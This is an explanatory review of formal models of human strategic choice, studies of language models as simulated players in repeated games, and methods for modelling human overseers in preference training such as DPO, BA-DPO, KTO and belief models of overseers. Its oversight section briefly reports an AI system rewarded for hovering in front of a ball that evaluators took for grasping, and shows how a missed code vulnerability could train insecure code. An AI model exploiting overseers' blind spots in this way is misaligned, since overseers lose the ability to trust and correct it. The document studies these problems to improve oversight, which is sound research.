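u = θ₁(1 − a)o + θ₂ / (1 + e^(−θ₃(a − 0.5))) + θ₄(1 − |a − 0.5|^θ₅)(ln(1 + o))^θ₆

The first term is the money the proposer keeps. The second rises with the offer, and Xie and colleagues interpret it as the proposer's expectation that the responder will accept. The third is largest at an even split, and they describe it as a concern for fairness that grows with the sum at stake.

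Because the equation is explicit, readers can work out what it predicts beyond the data. The first term grows in proportion to the sum, while the fairness term grows only with a power of the sum's logarithm. If θ₁ is above zero, self-interest outweighs fairness once the sum is large enough, and the predicted share falls towards zero. The direction is plausible, since the villagers in northeast India did offer smaller shares of larger sums. But the language model's explanation describes fairness as "intensified" by the sum, which gives the opposite impression and is a reason to read the equation as well. The fairness label is also untested, because Xie and colleagues fitted the equation only to offers and did not check the term against responders' behaviour.

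AutoBM's equation for rock-paper-scissors uses only the player's own recent moves and whether they won, whereas Wang and colleagues' program for human players counts the opponent's moves. Each is the best program that a search found for people playing this game. But the data came from different experiments, and many programs can predict almost equally well, so a mechanism in the best program is a hypothesis to test, as Wang and colleagues say of theirs.

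Program search can also produce equations that are explicit but hard to understand. AutoBM's auction equation has five terms, six fitted parameters and several constants chosen by the language model. For example, its "reference price" is 0.7 times an average of the last three sale prices plus 0.3 times the lowest current asking price. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that nothing limits how complicated the equations become, and suggest also scoring them for simplicity, as Wang and colleagues do.

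### Situations described in words

These models are easier to inspect than Centaur, but Centaur can take the text of an experiment as input. A payoff table omits much of what affects real decisions. Zhu and colleagues note that outcomes and the other side's intentions are often ambiguous outside the laboratory, and they see promise in networks that can process language.

One way to combine a language model with a formal model is to have the language model turn a description of the situation into payoffs or parameters and let the formal model choose. Suppose two cafés on the same street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. A café that opens alone does very well, two open cafés barely cover their costs, and both owners value a day off. The language model might put opening alone at 40, both opening at 5 and a day off at 20. A level-1 owner assumes the other chooses at random, so opening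 averages 22.5 and the owner opens. A level-2 owner expects the other to open and stays closed, because a day off is worth more than the 5 from both opening.

If the language model instead values the day off at 25, the level-1 owner stays closed and the level-2 owner opens. Both numbers fit the description, but the change reverses every prediction, so a single translation would give false confidence. Sampling many translations and averaging the predictions would at least show how much depends on the wording. People who know the café trade could also correct the numbers before the formal model uses them.

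The noise parameter presents a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues estimated η for payoffs between 1 and 50 points, where a point was worth a cent. There is no reason to expect the same value when the payoffs are invented scores for a day off or a month's profit. Translating a description into payoffs also discards differences in wording that leave the payoffs unchanged. If one description presents an outcome as a loss and another as a smaller gain, the payoff table is the same for both, although people often treat them differently. To keep that effect, the language model would have to supply a reference point, and the formal model would need prospect theory to use it.

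Researchers can test how well the language model translates descriptions into payoff tables separately from the choice rule. They can describe games with known payoffs, such as those of Zhu and colleagues, in ordinary language and compare the language model's tables with the originals. They can then run the formal model on both sets of tables and measure how much less accurately it predicts human choices when it uses the translated ones. The human choices needed for this test are already available, and *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them with the choices language models make when they play the games themselves.

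## Beliefs about other players and learning over repeated rounds

Zhu and colleagues studied games without feedback, but many experiments last ten or a hundred rounds. In these, a simulated participant has to form a belief about the other players from their past actions, choose an action that fits this belief, and revise the belief after each result. A model can match human choices in the first round and still fail at any of these steps.

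Most of the models tested so far are poor stand-ins for people, though for different reasons. Open models contain more information about their opponents than they use, and several models from 2024 and early 2025 kept to habits that people dropped. GPT-5 is also a poor stand-in, because it adapts better than people do.

### From observation to belief

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs in the activations of three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two options per player, a simplified poker with three players and 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff.

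The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate something hidden, such as an opponent's card, from a model's activations just before it chooses. They call the estimate an internal belief, without assuming that the model uses it. They also asked the models the same questions in words. For four of the five hidden facts, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers. Asking a simulated participant what it expects from the other players may therefore reveal less than its activations contain.

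Internal beliefs became less accurate when the models had to combine several inferences. In one test, the prompt described two possible opponents by how often each played A, and probes of the larger models identified the right opponent more than 75 percent of the time. When each opponent behaved differently in blue and red rounds, accuracy fell below 65 percent. When the models had to work out each opponent's behaviour from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

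In the simplest case, where the task is to estimate how often an opponent plays A, a formula trained only on the record of moves did almost as well as the probe. The probe may therefore be detecting little more than a tally of moves already in the prompt, so "belief" may be too strong a word for what it detects.

### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned in 1,000 two-option games by making the best reply to their internal beliefs. These replies would have earned more than the models' actual choices in about 95 percent of games. Llama's choices achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random play, equivalent to picking the better option about two thirds of the time when games are weighted by their stakes.

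Sobotka and colleagues compared the models with optimal play, not with people, so their 95 percent figure doesn't show that people would have done better. A person who chooses by quantal response always gives the worse option some probability, and so also falls short of the best reply in nearly every game.

One part of the gap looks unlike human noise. The models often gave the best reply a probability above 90 percent when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Quantal response can't explain this difference because it depends on payoffs, not labels. Stating the internal belief in the prompt reduced the label bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

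The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed in games with two options but reappeared in games with three.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested a prompt that doesn't require the model to turn its beliefs into actions itself. In their inspection game, an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that anticipated their reactions. With this prompt, the model only predicted the employer's next move, and the best reply to that prediction was used as its choice.

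| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | |

The 67 human players did about as well as GPT-5 and as GPT-4.1 with the prediction step. Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement from this step to better reasoning about the opponent, but this can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek and Gemini also earned much more with the step, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than a coin flip and Gemini's were worse. The algorithm exploited predictable players, and groups that switched between options more often tended to earn more, so the prediction step may have helped mainly by making the models harder to predict.

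### Revising beliefs after each round

Bayes' rule specifies how far a belief should move. If one type of opponent plays A 80 percent of the time and another plays it 40 percent of the time, each A should double the odds in favour of the first type. Sobotka and colleagues correlated these ideal changes with the changes in the models' internal beliefs. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the two-option games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's beliefs moved by about the right amount at first but by too little later.

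Llama's memory of the opponent's moves was also uneven. In round 15, the probes recovered the first and latest moves from its activations most easily, and those in the middle least easily. In tasks where players learn from outcomes alone, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models relied on recent outcomes much more than people did.

In rock-paper-scissors, a fixed habit can look like learning. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play 50 rounds against each of two bots from an earlier human experiment. The "stay" bot repeats its move after a win and switches to the move that beat it after a loss. The "switch" bot repeats its move after a loss and switches to the move it just beat after a win. Each bot follows its rule 80 percent of the time.

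| Player | Wins minus losses, stay bot | Wins minus losses, switch bot |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Average of six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.0 | +0.7 |

After losing, many of the models changed to the move that their last one would have beaten. For example, a model that had just lost with scissors to rock would play paper next. Paper beats the stay bot, which repeats rock, but loses to the switch bot, which changes to scissors. The same unchanging rule thus explains both the models' success against the stay bot and their failure against the switch bot.

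People changed their play against the switch bot, repeating a winning move over 20 percentage points more often. This is the right adjustment because the bot repeats its losing move, so the same winning move works again.

In other experiments, models adapted better than people. In the longer rock-paper-scissors games of Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 discovered opponents' patterns sooner than people did. Sohail and colleagues used opponents at three different depths of reasoning, for 40 rounds each. They found that GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to the opponent and outperformed the 184 human players.

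Zheng and colleagues used older models and ran only three matches for each model and bot, while Wang and colleagues gave their models up to 300 rounds and told them to consider the opponent's strategy. The age of the models is probably the most important difference between the studies, but no study has run old and new models through the same protocol. DeepSeek-R1 did worst against the switch bot even though it is a reasoning model, so being a reasoning model was not enough to do well.

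### Contributions to a common fund

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. In the version that Teo simulated, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one token costs the giver a net 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. A selfish player gives nothing, but people usually start by giving about half their tokens and then give less and less.

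Teo's simulated players did not. The table gives the average change per round for each size of Qwen 2.5, across all the settings tried. The other columns give last-round contributions for instruction-trained models with a neutral prompt.

| Player | Change per round (tokens) | Last round | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.91 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 0.5B | +0.24 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
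| Qwen 1.5B | +0.13 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 3B | +0.19 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.13 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 14B | +0.16 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 32B | +0.15 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

In the punishment version, players can pay to take tokens from others after each round. This option makes people contribute far more, but it slightly lowered the models' contributions. Models of three sizes punished the more generous players more heavily.

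Teo also told the 32B model when it had reached the final round. People typically contribute less then, since nobody can retaliate. The model gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, an exception that Teo treats as noise. However, it gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end and had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response that suits the category of game and then repeats it, without updating its beliefs or reasoning backward from the end of the game.

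This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A reasoning player would also cooperate more when the game may continue, and a rising trend doesn't prove that a player ignores the others. When asked how much it would give for different contributions by the others, the 32B model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they gave, much like people who cooperate conditionally. Such players' contributions can fall or rise. Suppose everyone starts by giving 10 tokens, then gives 2 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average from the previous round. Contributions fall to 8, then 6.8, and approach 5. If everyone instead gives 6 tokens plus 0.6 times that average, contributions rise to 12, then 13.2, and approach 15. Both groups respond equally strongly to what others give, but players in the second give 4 tokens more for any given average.

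The label "level-k" also fits poorly. In this game, the best reply is to give nothing whatever the others do, so every player above level 0 should contribute zero from the start. In the beauty contest, the 32B model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the second step in ruling out numbers too high to win. Nagel's steps start from 50 and do not include it.

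The paper is an independent researcher's working draft and contains inconsistencies. One passage states that contributions rose under every combination of settings, but another mentions a few combinations where they fell, by as much as 0.63 tokens a round. The paper also reports that compressing the models has no systematic effect, although heavier compression moved the 3B model's beauty contest guess from about 44.5 to 0.9. The models' failure to match the human decline in contributions is still the most secure of Teo's results, because it is large and appears at every model size.

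Even so, the result may not extend beyond Qwen 2.5. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that cooperation did decline over ten rounds among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. It began at roughly 40 to 60 percent, and by the end the players had mostly settled on keeping their money.

Their game had three players, who could give only 10 or nothing. The prompts told players to be cooperative or selfish, included worked examples of payoffs, and gave the number of the current round. Each of these features, and the choice of models, could encourage a decline in cooperation. The return on a contribution is a less likely cause, because cooperation fell throughout the range tested, from 0.37 to 0.97 per unit given, which includes Teo's 0.4.

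Huynh and colleagues included no human players, so their study shows that models can produce a decline but can't establish that the decline is human-like. Last-round behaviour also varies between models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which leading models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Zheng and colleagues also repeated a prisoner's dilemma experiment that Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005. Each player got 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got 10. Some matches had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a stated probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same lengths on average. The table shows how often players cooperated, in percent.

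| Average length | People, fixed end | Models, fixed end | People, chance of continuing | Models, chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 16 | 9 | 33 |
| 2 rounds | 10 | 21 | 27 | 38 |
| 4 rounds | 21 | 24 | 38 | 38 |

A game with zero chance of continuing is the same as a single-round game. People treated the two descriptions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned continuation. As the chance of continuing rose from 0 to 0.75, the models' cooperation hardly changed, while people's quadrupled.

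The exact match of 38 percent in the last row is a coincidence of averaging, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 99 percent of those choices and DeepSeek-R1 in less than 1 percent. Combining models this way creates different types of player but does not ensure that the mixture resembles the human one.

### Why temperature does not create types of player

Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of a model's answers but never changes their order. If an answer has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T).

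Suppose half of a human group gives nothing to the fund and half gives all 20 tokens. A model gives 10 tokens with a probability of 80 percent, and 0 or 20 with 10 percent each. At temperature 2, these become about 59, 21 and 21 percent. Even at an extremely high temperature, each answer gets a third. Giving 10 therefore never becomes less common than giving 0 or 20, although no human in the group gives 10. (If the model reasons in writing first, temperature can also alter the reasoning, so the rule holds strictly only for a direct answer of one fragment.)

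Over repeated rounds, a free rider gives nothing again and again. A simulated player that draws anew each round, with a 10 percent chance of giving nothing, will practically never do so ten times in a row. Temperature therefore adds noise to one kind of player without reproducing the consistent differences between people.

Teo found the same limit in the data. A measure of relative spread was 0.200 for people and 0.109 for a single combination of settings. Pooling several combinations raised the latter figure to 0.179.

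Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) found in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* that changing the prompt can also add variation. Their models played sellers who set a minimum price in 60 auctions, each with the demographic profile of a real participant. The table shows entropy, which is higher when choices spread more evenly over more prices.

| Sellers | Entropy of prices (bits) |
|---|---|
| People | 5.08 |
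| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no added instruction | 1.43 to 2.96 |
| The same models, told to seek risk | 2.96 to 3.56 |
| The same models, told to avoid risk | 1.67 to 2.74 |
| GPT-4o, shown a person's first 30 rounds | 4.54 to 4.75 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that, under all these treatments, models vary less from round to round than people do. But they describe calculating entropy within each round and then averaging, so their measure reflects differences between sellers as much as changes in one seller's behavior.

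Showing GPT-4o 30 rounds, half of a person's session, brought its prices very close to the human distribution. Shuffling those rounds made almost no difference. GPT-4o therefore seems to have copied the range of prices the person used rather than continued a process of learning, for which the order should have mattered. In one published example, it missed the person's sudden change of strategy.

### Recall or limited reasoning

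In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a May paper that predates the working draft, Teo (2026) offers a general explanation of the gap. Teo models a human choice as the standard theoretical answer plus a deviation δ, which arises because people's capacity for reasoning is limited. Teo argues that in well-known games a language model reproduces the standard answer from its training text and so has a δ of about zero. The paper reports no experiments.

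Results from the public goods game count against this account. The game is among the best known in economics, and its standard answer, the equilibrium, is to give nothing. Yet Teo's own simulated players gave 8 to 16 tokens in the last round, further from the equilibrium than the 3 tokens people gave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also departed from the equilibrium by always cooperating in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. So if the models are recalling something, it is often not the equilibrium.

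The May paper proposes a useful test for repeated games. It predicts that, after allowing for the state of the game, a person's choice will still depend on their previous choice but a model's will not. No study has run exactly this test, but the closest evidence is against the prediction about models. In Zheng and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games, the next move depended significantly on the last result in 63 of 126 model runs (50%), compared with 36 of 90 people (40%). Models do react to what has just happened, though often by a rigid rule.

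### What a learning theory would add

Level-k theory describes a single decision. The prompt "you are a level-2 thinker" assigns a depth of reasoning but doesn't specify how to use the results of earlier rounds. Manning and Horton's prompts let a player vary between levels, which would produce changes from round to round, but the theory doesn't link those changes to earlier results.

In some games a small repair is enough. In the beauty contest, level-0 players could repeat the last round's average instead of guessing 50. If that average was 37, level-1 players would guess about 25, then 16, then 11 over the next three rounds. Guesses would fall as if people were thinking harder, although everyone stayed at level 1. The repair doesn't help in the public goods game, where the best reply is the same whatever level-0 players do.

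Experience-weighted attraction, a theory by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, describes the learning itself. Each option j has an attraction A_j, which changes after every round t. In a common version,

A_j(t) = [φ N(t−1) A_j(t−1) + w_j π_j(t)] / N(t), with N(t) = φ N(t−1) + 1

Here π_j(t) is what option j earned or would have earned in that round. The weight w_j is 1 for the option the player chose and δ for the others (this δ is unrelated to the one in the May paper). N counts past experience, and φ sets how slowly that experience fades. The player then chooses by the quantal response formula, with attractions in place of expected utilities. A player with δ = 0 learns only from the payoffs they received, while a player with δ = 1 learns just as much from what the other options would have earned.

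A player in the 11–20 game who at first expects a random opponent gives 19 an attraction of 21 and 18 an attraction of 20. If both players request 19, this player gets 19 shekels but would have got 38 by requesting 18. With φ at 0.9 and N starting at 1, the attraction of 19 becomes 19.9, while that of 18 becomes 29.5 if δ is 1 and 9.5 if δ is 0. The player will probably undercut next time if δ is 1, and will probably stay at 19 if δ is 0.

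The theory can also produce a gradual decline in contributions. When all four players in Teo's game give 10 tokens, each earns 26, but any one of them would have earned 32 by giving nothing. A "self-tuning" version sets δ to 1 for options that would have paid at least as much as the chosen one, so the attraction of giving less grows from round to round. But the theory relies only on past rounds, so it can't explain why people cut their contributions when they know they are in the last one.

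Level-k theory can supply a player's first choice, and a learning theory can then describe how that choice changes. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, took the starting attractions from the cognitive hierarchy and the remaining parameters from earlier guessing games. In a two-player beauty contest, the resulting player guessed 11 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while people averaged 29, with a standard deviation of 28. The people played only once, so this poor match barely tests the theory as an account of learning.

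To use the theory in a simulation, a program could update the attractions after each round and either make the choice itself or pass the attractions to a language model. Sobotka and colleagues' results favour letting the program choose, because stating a belief in the prompt did not reliably lead the models to act well on it.

Experience-weighted attraction leaves out any anticipation of how a player's own moves will influence the opponent. In the inspection game of Sohail and colleagues, the model that best fitted people's choices assumes that they do anticipate this influence, but it fitted only moderately better than a model of an equilibrium player who never learns. A demanding test of either theory would fit its parameters on one repeated game, have simulated players play whole sessions of another, and compare how their choices and real people's choices change over the rounds.

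## Modelling the people who oversee AI systems

When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, an overseer (a person who judges, rewards or corrects an AI system's behaviour) compares two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program learns to give each answer a reward, a number for how good it is, and further training makes high-reward answers more likely. To learn these rewards, the program needs a theory of how people choose. It applies the theory in reverse to infer people's values from their choices, so a wrong theory gives the AI system the wrong goal.

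### The choice model inside training

The usual theory is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO*, it gives the probability that an overseer prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]))

This is the quantal response formula, with rewards in place of expected utilities and the precision η set to 1. If 82 percent of votes go to y₁, its estimated reward is 1.5 higher than the alternative's. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on the votes without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

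Because η is fixed, any loss of consistency lowers the inferred difference in value. If tired overseers split 60 to 40 on the same pair of answers, the inferred difference falls from 1.5 to 0.4, although the difference matters to them as much as before. Difficulty could have the same effect. People chose less reliably in Zhu and colleagues' more complex games, and if this also holds for judging answers, training will undervalue qualities that are hard to assess.

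A systematic bias does more damage, because it can change which option seems better. For example, a person with a loss aversion of 2.25 declines the coin flip that wins 15 or loses 10. A program that models people as maximising expected value can explain consistent refusals only by treating the loss of 10 as worse than the gain of 15 is good. If the data also show that the person starts to accept once the prize passes 22.5, the program will value the loss at −22.5.

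This matters when the program acts on the person's behalf. If it were offered 100 of these flips as a package, it would value them at −375 and decline. But the package wins 250 on average and produces a net loss less than 2 percent of the time. Someone who applies a loss aversion of 2.25 to the total would accept it.

A language model interpreting people's choices would probably still assume that those choices are nearly rational, since GPT-4o inferred preferences much as human observers did in tests by Liu, Geng and colleagues.

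### Why behaviour cannot reveal both values and biases

Replacing expected value with prospect theory would correct the coin-flip error only if loss aversion is a mistake rather than part of what the person wants. Someone who truly minds each separate loss that much would refuse the same flips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour alone cannot distinguish such cases.

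They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour π, and it includes all the person's biases:

p(R) = π

The learner knows the person's behaviour π perfectly and has to infer their planner p and reward function R. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any values. A person who always refuses the coin flip might have no preferences and refuse out of habit, might value refusing and maximise perfectly, or might hate refusing and always choose the worst option. The person would refuse every time in all three cases, so watching them for longer would not show which explanation is right.

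Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour probably would not identify a person's real values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every pair of p and R contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three absurd accounts come close to that minimum, while a realistic one, with particular values and biases, is probably longer. Reversing both the values and the planner in the realistic account gives an account of about the same length with the opposite values. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language that favours the realistic account.

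Learning what people value is still possible under this result, but the learner has to start with assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and people make them about each other and often agree on them. The result does limit what a formal theory of choice can contribute. Fitting prospect theory to someone's choices can show that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, but not whether an AI system should respect that weight or correct for it.

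The same problem arises in current training methods. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a bias to the Bradley–Terry formula. Overseer k sees the reward of an answer as

r(y) + θ_k δ(y)

where δ is 1 if the answer has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two answers differ only in length, and the votes of two overseers imply that they favour the longer one by 1.5 and 0.5. Length may be worth nothing, with biases of 1.5 and 0.5. Or it may be worth 1, with biases of 0.5 and −0.5. Both accounts predict the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can reveal how overseers' biases differ from one another, but not how much bias they all share.

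Their method therefore needs a target from outside the data. By default, the target is how common the attribute was before training, but developers can set another. One test used computer-generated votes that favoured answers signed with certain kinds of first name. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured signature from about one half to 0.96, and the new method removed 81 to 95 percent of that shift. With real votes from 227 people, it removed about half of DPO's tendency to lengthen answers. The votes do not show whether the longer answers were better, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement. Developers also have to name the attribute in advance, so the method does not correct biases that nobody has thought of.

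Even a learner with reasonable assumptions will get some details of human choice wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. But such cases may be rare, and the 2022 paper also shows that, under some further assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In its experiments with several human biases, better human models consistently led to more accurate inferred rewards.

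Some assumptions are also safer than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that inference that assumes noisy choices is robust to a fair range of errors in that assumption, while inference that assumes perfect choices is robust to none. A more elaborate model can also be worse than a simple one. The survey describes work by Milli and Dragan in which a learner that wrongly assumes a person is deliberately teaching it does worse than one that wrongly assumes the person is simply doing the task. A theory of overseers therefore needs testing on overseers before it replaces the standard formula, however well it predicts choices between gambles.

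### What the overseer believes the AI did

Feedback can also mislead because the overseer is wrong about what happened. In an early experiment, an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, but evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a judgement of what the overseer believes happened. A learner that accounts for the overseer's mistaken belief that the hand grasped the ball would treat the approval as evidence in favour of grasping, not hovering.

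Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour ξ by a list of features. λ_i(ξ) is how strongly feature i is really present, and R_i is how much the overseer values that feature. The true value of the behaviour is

G(ξ) = Σ λ_i(ξ) R_i

The overseer sees only an observation o and forms a belief ε_i(o) about each feature. The feedback is then

F(o) = Σ ε_i(o) R_i

(Lang and Forré write G with a subscript instead of F.) The values R are the same in both formulas, so a learner that knows ε can work out R from the feedback and put it into the first formula to get the true value. The features, the two functions λ and ε, and any restrictions on R together form a human belief model.

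In one of their examples, an overseer reviews code written by an AI system. The table shows what the overseer believes about five blocks of code. Suppose the overseer's values, which the learner doesn't know, are −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. These values produce the ratings in the last column. The overseer is right about every block except the fourth, which has a vulnerability they missed.

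| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the learner has only the first four blocks. Block 4 shows that validity is worth 3. Block 1 then gives −2 for a syntax error, and block 2 gives 1 for simplicity. But the overseer never believed that a vulnerability was present, so any value for vulnerabilities fits the ratings, even a positive one. If the learner guessed a positive value, an AI system trained on that guess would learn to write insecure code.

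The learner can solve the problem by using block 5, where the overseer notices the vulnerability. The rating of −2 there shows that a vulnerability is worth −5, so the learner can correct the overseer's mistaken rating of block 4 from 3 to −2.

A learner that assumed the overseer saw everything would do worse. From the first four blocks, it would estimate the value of a vulnerability at zero, because the overseer rated block 4 as if it had none. With all five, it would have two blocks with identical features but ratings of 3 and −2. The best compromise would be a value of −2.5, half the true penalty.

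Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the overseer's feedback determines the true value of every possible behaviour. This holds whenever weighted sums of the overseer's beliefs can reproduce the real features of any behaviour. The overseer has to catch only some vulnerabilities, but the learner has to know which ones the overseer missed.

Nobody can list all the features a real overseer has in mind, so Lang and Forré also ask when a substitute model is good enough. A substitute covers the true belief model if, whatever the overseer's values, it can reproduce both the feedback and the true value of every behaviour. A complete substitute that covers the true model leads to the right values, even if its features look nothing like the overseer's.

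These two requirements are in tension, because a flexible substitute covers the true model more easily but may leave more values consistent with the feedback. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The overseer watches from below, so positions that mirror each other vertically look the same. A substitute that gives pressing the button a separate value in every position covers the true model, but the feedback isn't enough to determine the separate values for mirrored positions. Assuming that the overseer doesn't care how the scene is rotated or reflected removes the ambiguity.

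For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's activations as the features. One capable model would represent what really happened, and a second version what the overseer believes. The learner would fit a linear formula that uses the second version's activations to predict the feedback, then apply that formula to the first version's activations.

The second version needs a model with the overseer's blind spots. If the overseer only lacks information, withholding it from the model may be enough. If the overseer cannot understand what they see, Lang and Forré suggest using an earlier stage of the model's training, or a prompt to think "like a typical human evaluator". They have not tested any of this, and they note that such a prompt may change a model's answers without changing its internal representations. This is a concern because Sobotka and colleagues' probes often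 recovered hidden facts from models' activations more accurately than the models reported them. A model playing an overseer who missed a vulnerability might still represent the vulnerability internally, and the substitute would then no longer cover the overseer's actual beliefs.

The main theory also assumes that overseers can report how good they believe a behaviour is. It corrects for what they failed to see but not for biases in how they choose, so loss aversion would still distort the result. Lang and Forré leave the combination of belief models and choice models to future work.

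### Prospect theory as a training objective

Ethayarajh and colleagues built prospect theory into training itself. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer and no comparisons. In place of money, the "outcome" of an answer y to a prompt x is how much more likely the model has become to give it during training:

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

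Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy from before. The reference point z₀ is roughly the average of r over the model's own answers. Training then raises the value

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer, and v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the S-shaped curve of quantal response. A larger β makes the value level off sooner, and λ_D and λ_U set how much the two kinds of answer count.

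The formula keeps prospect theory's reference point and diminishing sensitivity but little else. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting, arguing that people never see the full range of a model's possible answers. By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so there is no loss aversion. After adjusting for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, they recommend giving desirable ones up to one and a half times as much weight, whereas loss aversion would give more weight to undesirable ones.

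The table shows scores for a seven-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training, in percent.

| Training | School maths problems | Difficult reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable answers count twice | 47.0 | 30.5 |
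| KTO, desirable answers count twice | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO also matched or beat DPO in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The reference point and the curve help, but the setting closest to human loss aversion, which gives undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, did much worse than the default.

These gains are weak evidence that prospect theory describes evaluators. The tasks in the table have correct answers, so no evaluator's psychology affects the scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve psychology. Because the curve flattens at both ends, KTO learns almost nothing from examples that are extremely hard or easy for the model to fit, and some of the hard ones are mislabelled. People preferred KTO's answers to DPO's by a larger margin than a language model acting as judge did, but this doesn't show that people evaluate answers by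 this formula. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not fit the value function to evaluators' judgements of text, and write that the monetary version is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

*MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the idea to safe control of continuous movements. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add the probability weighting that KTO lacks. They argue that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme outputs, and that training should sample outputs according to these perceived probabilities. They prove that clipping, a standard technique for stabilising training, is a special case of this distortion.

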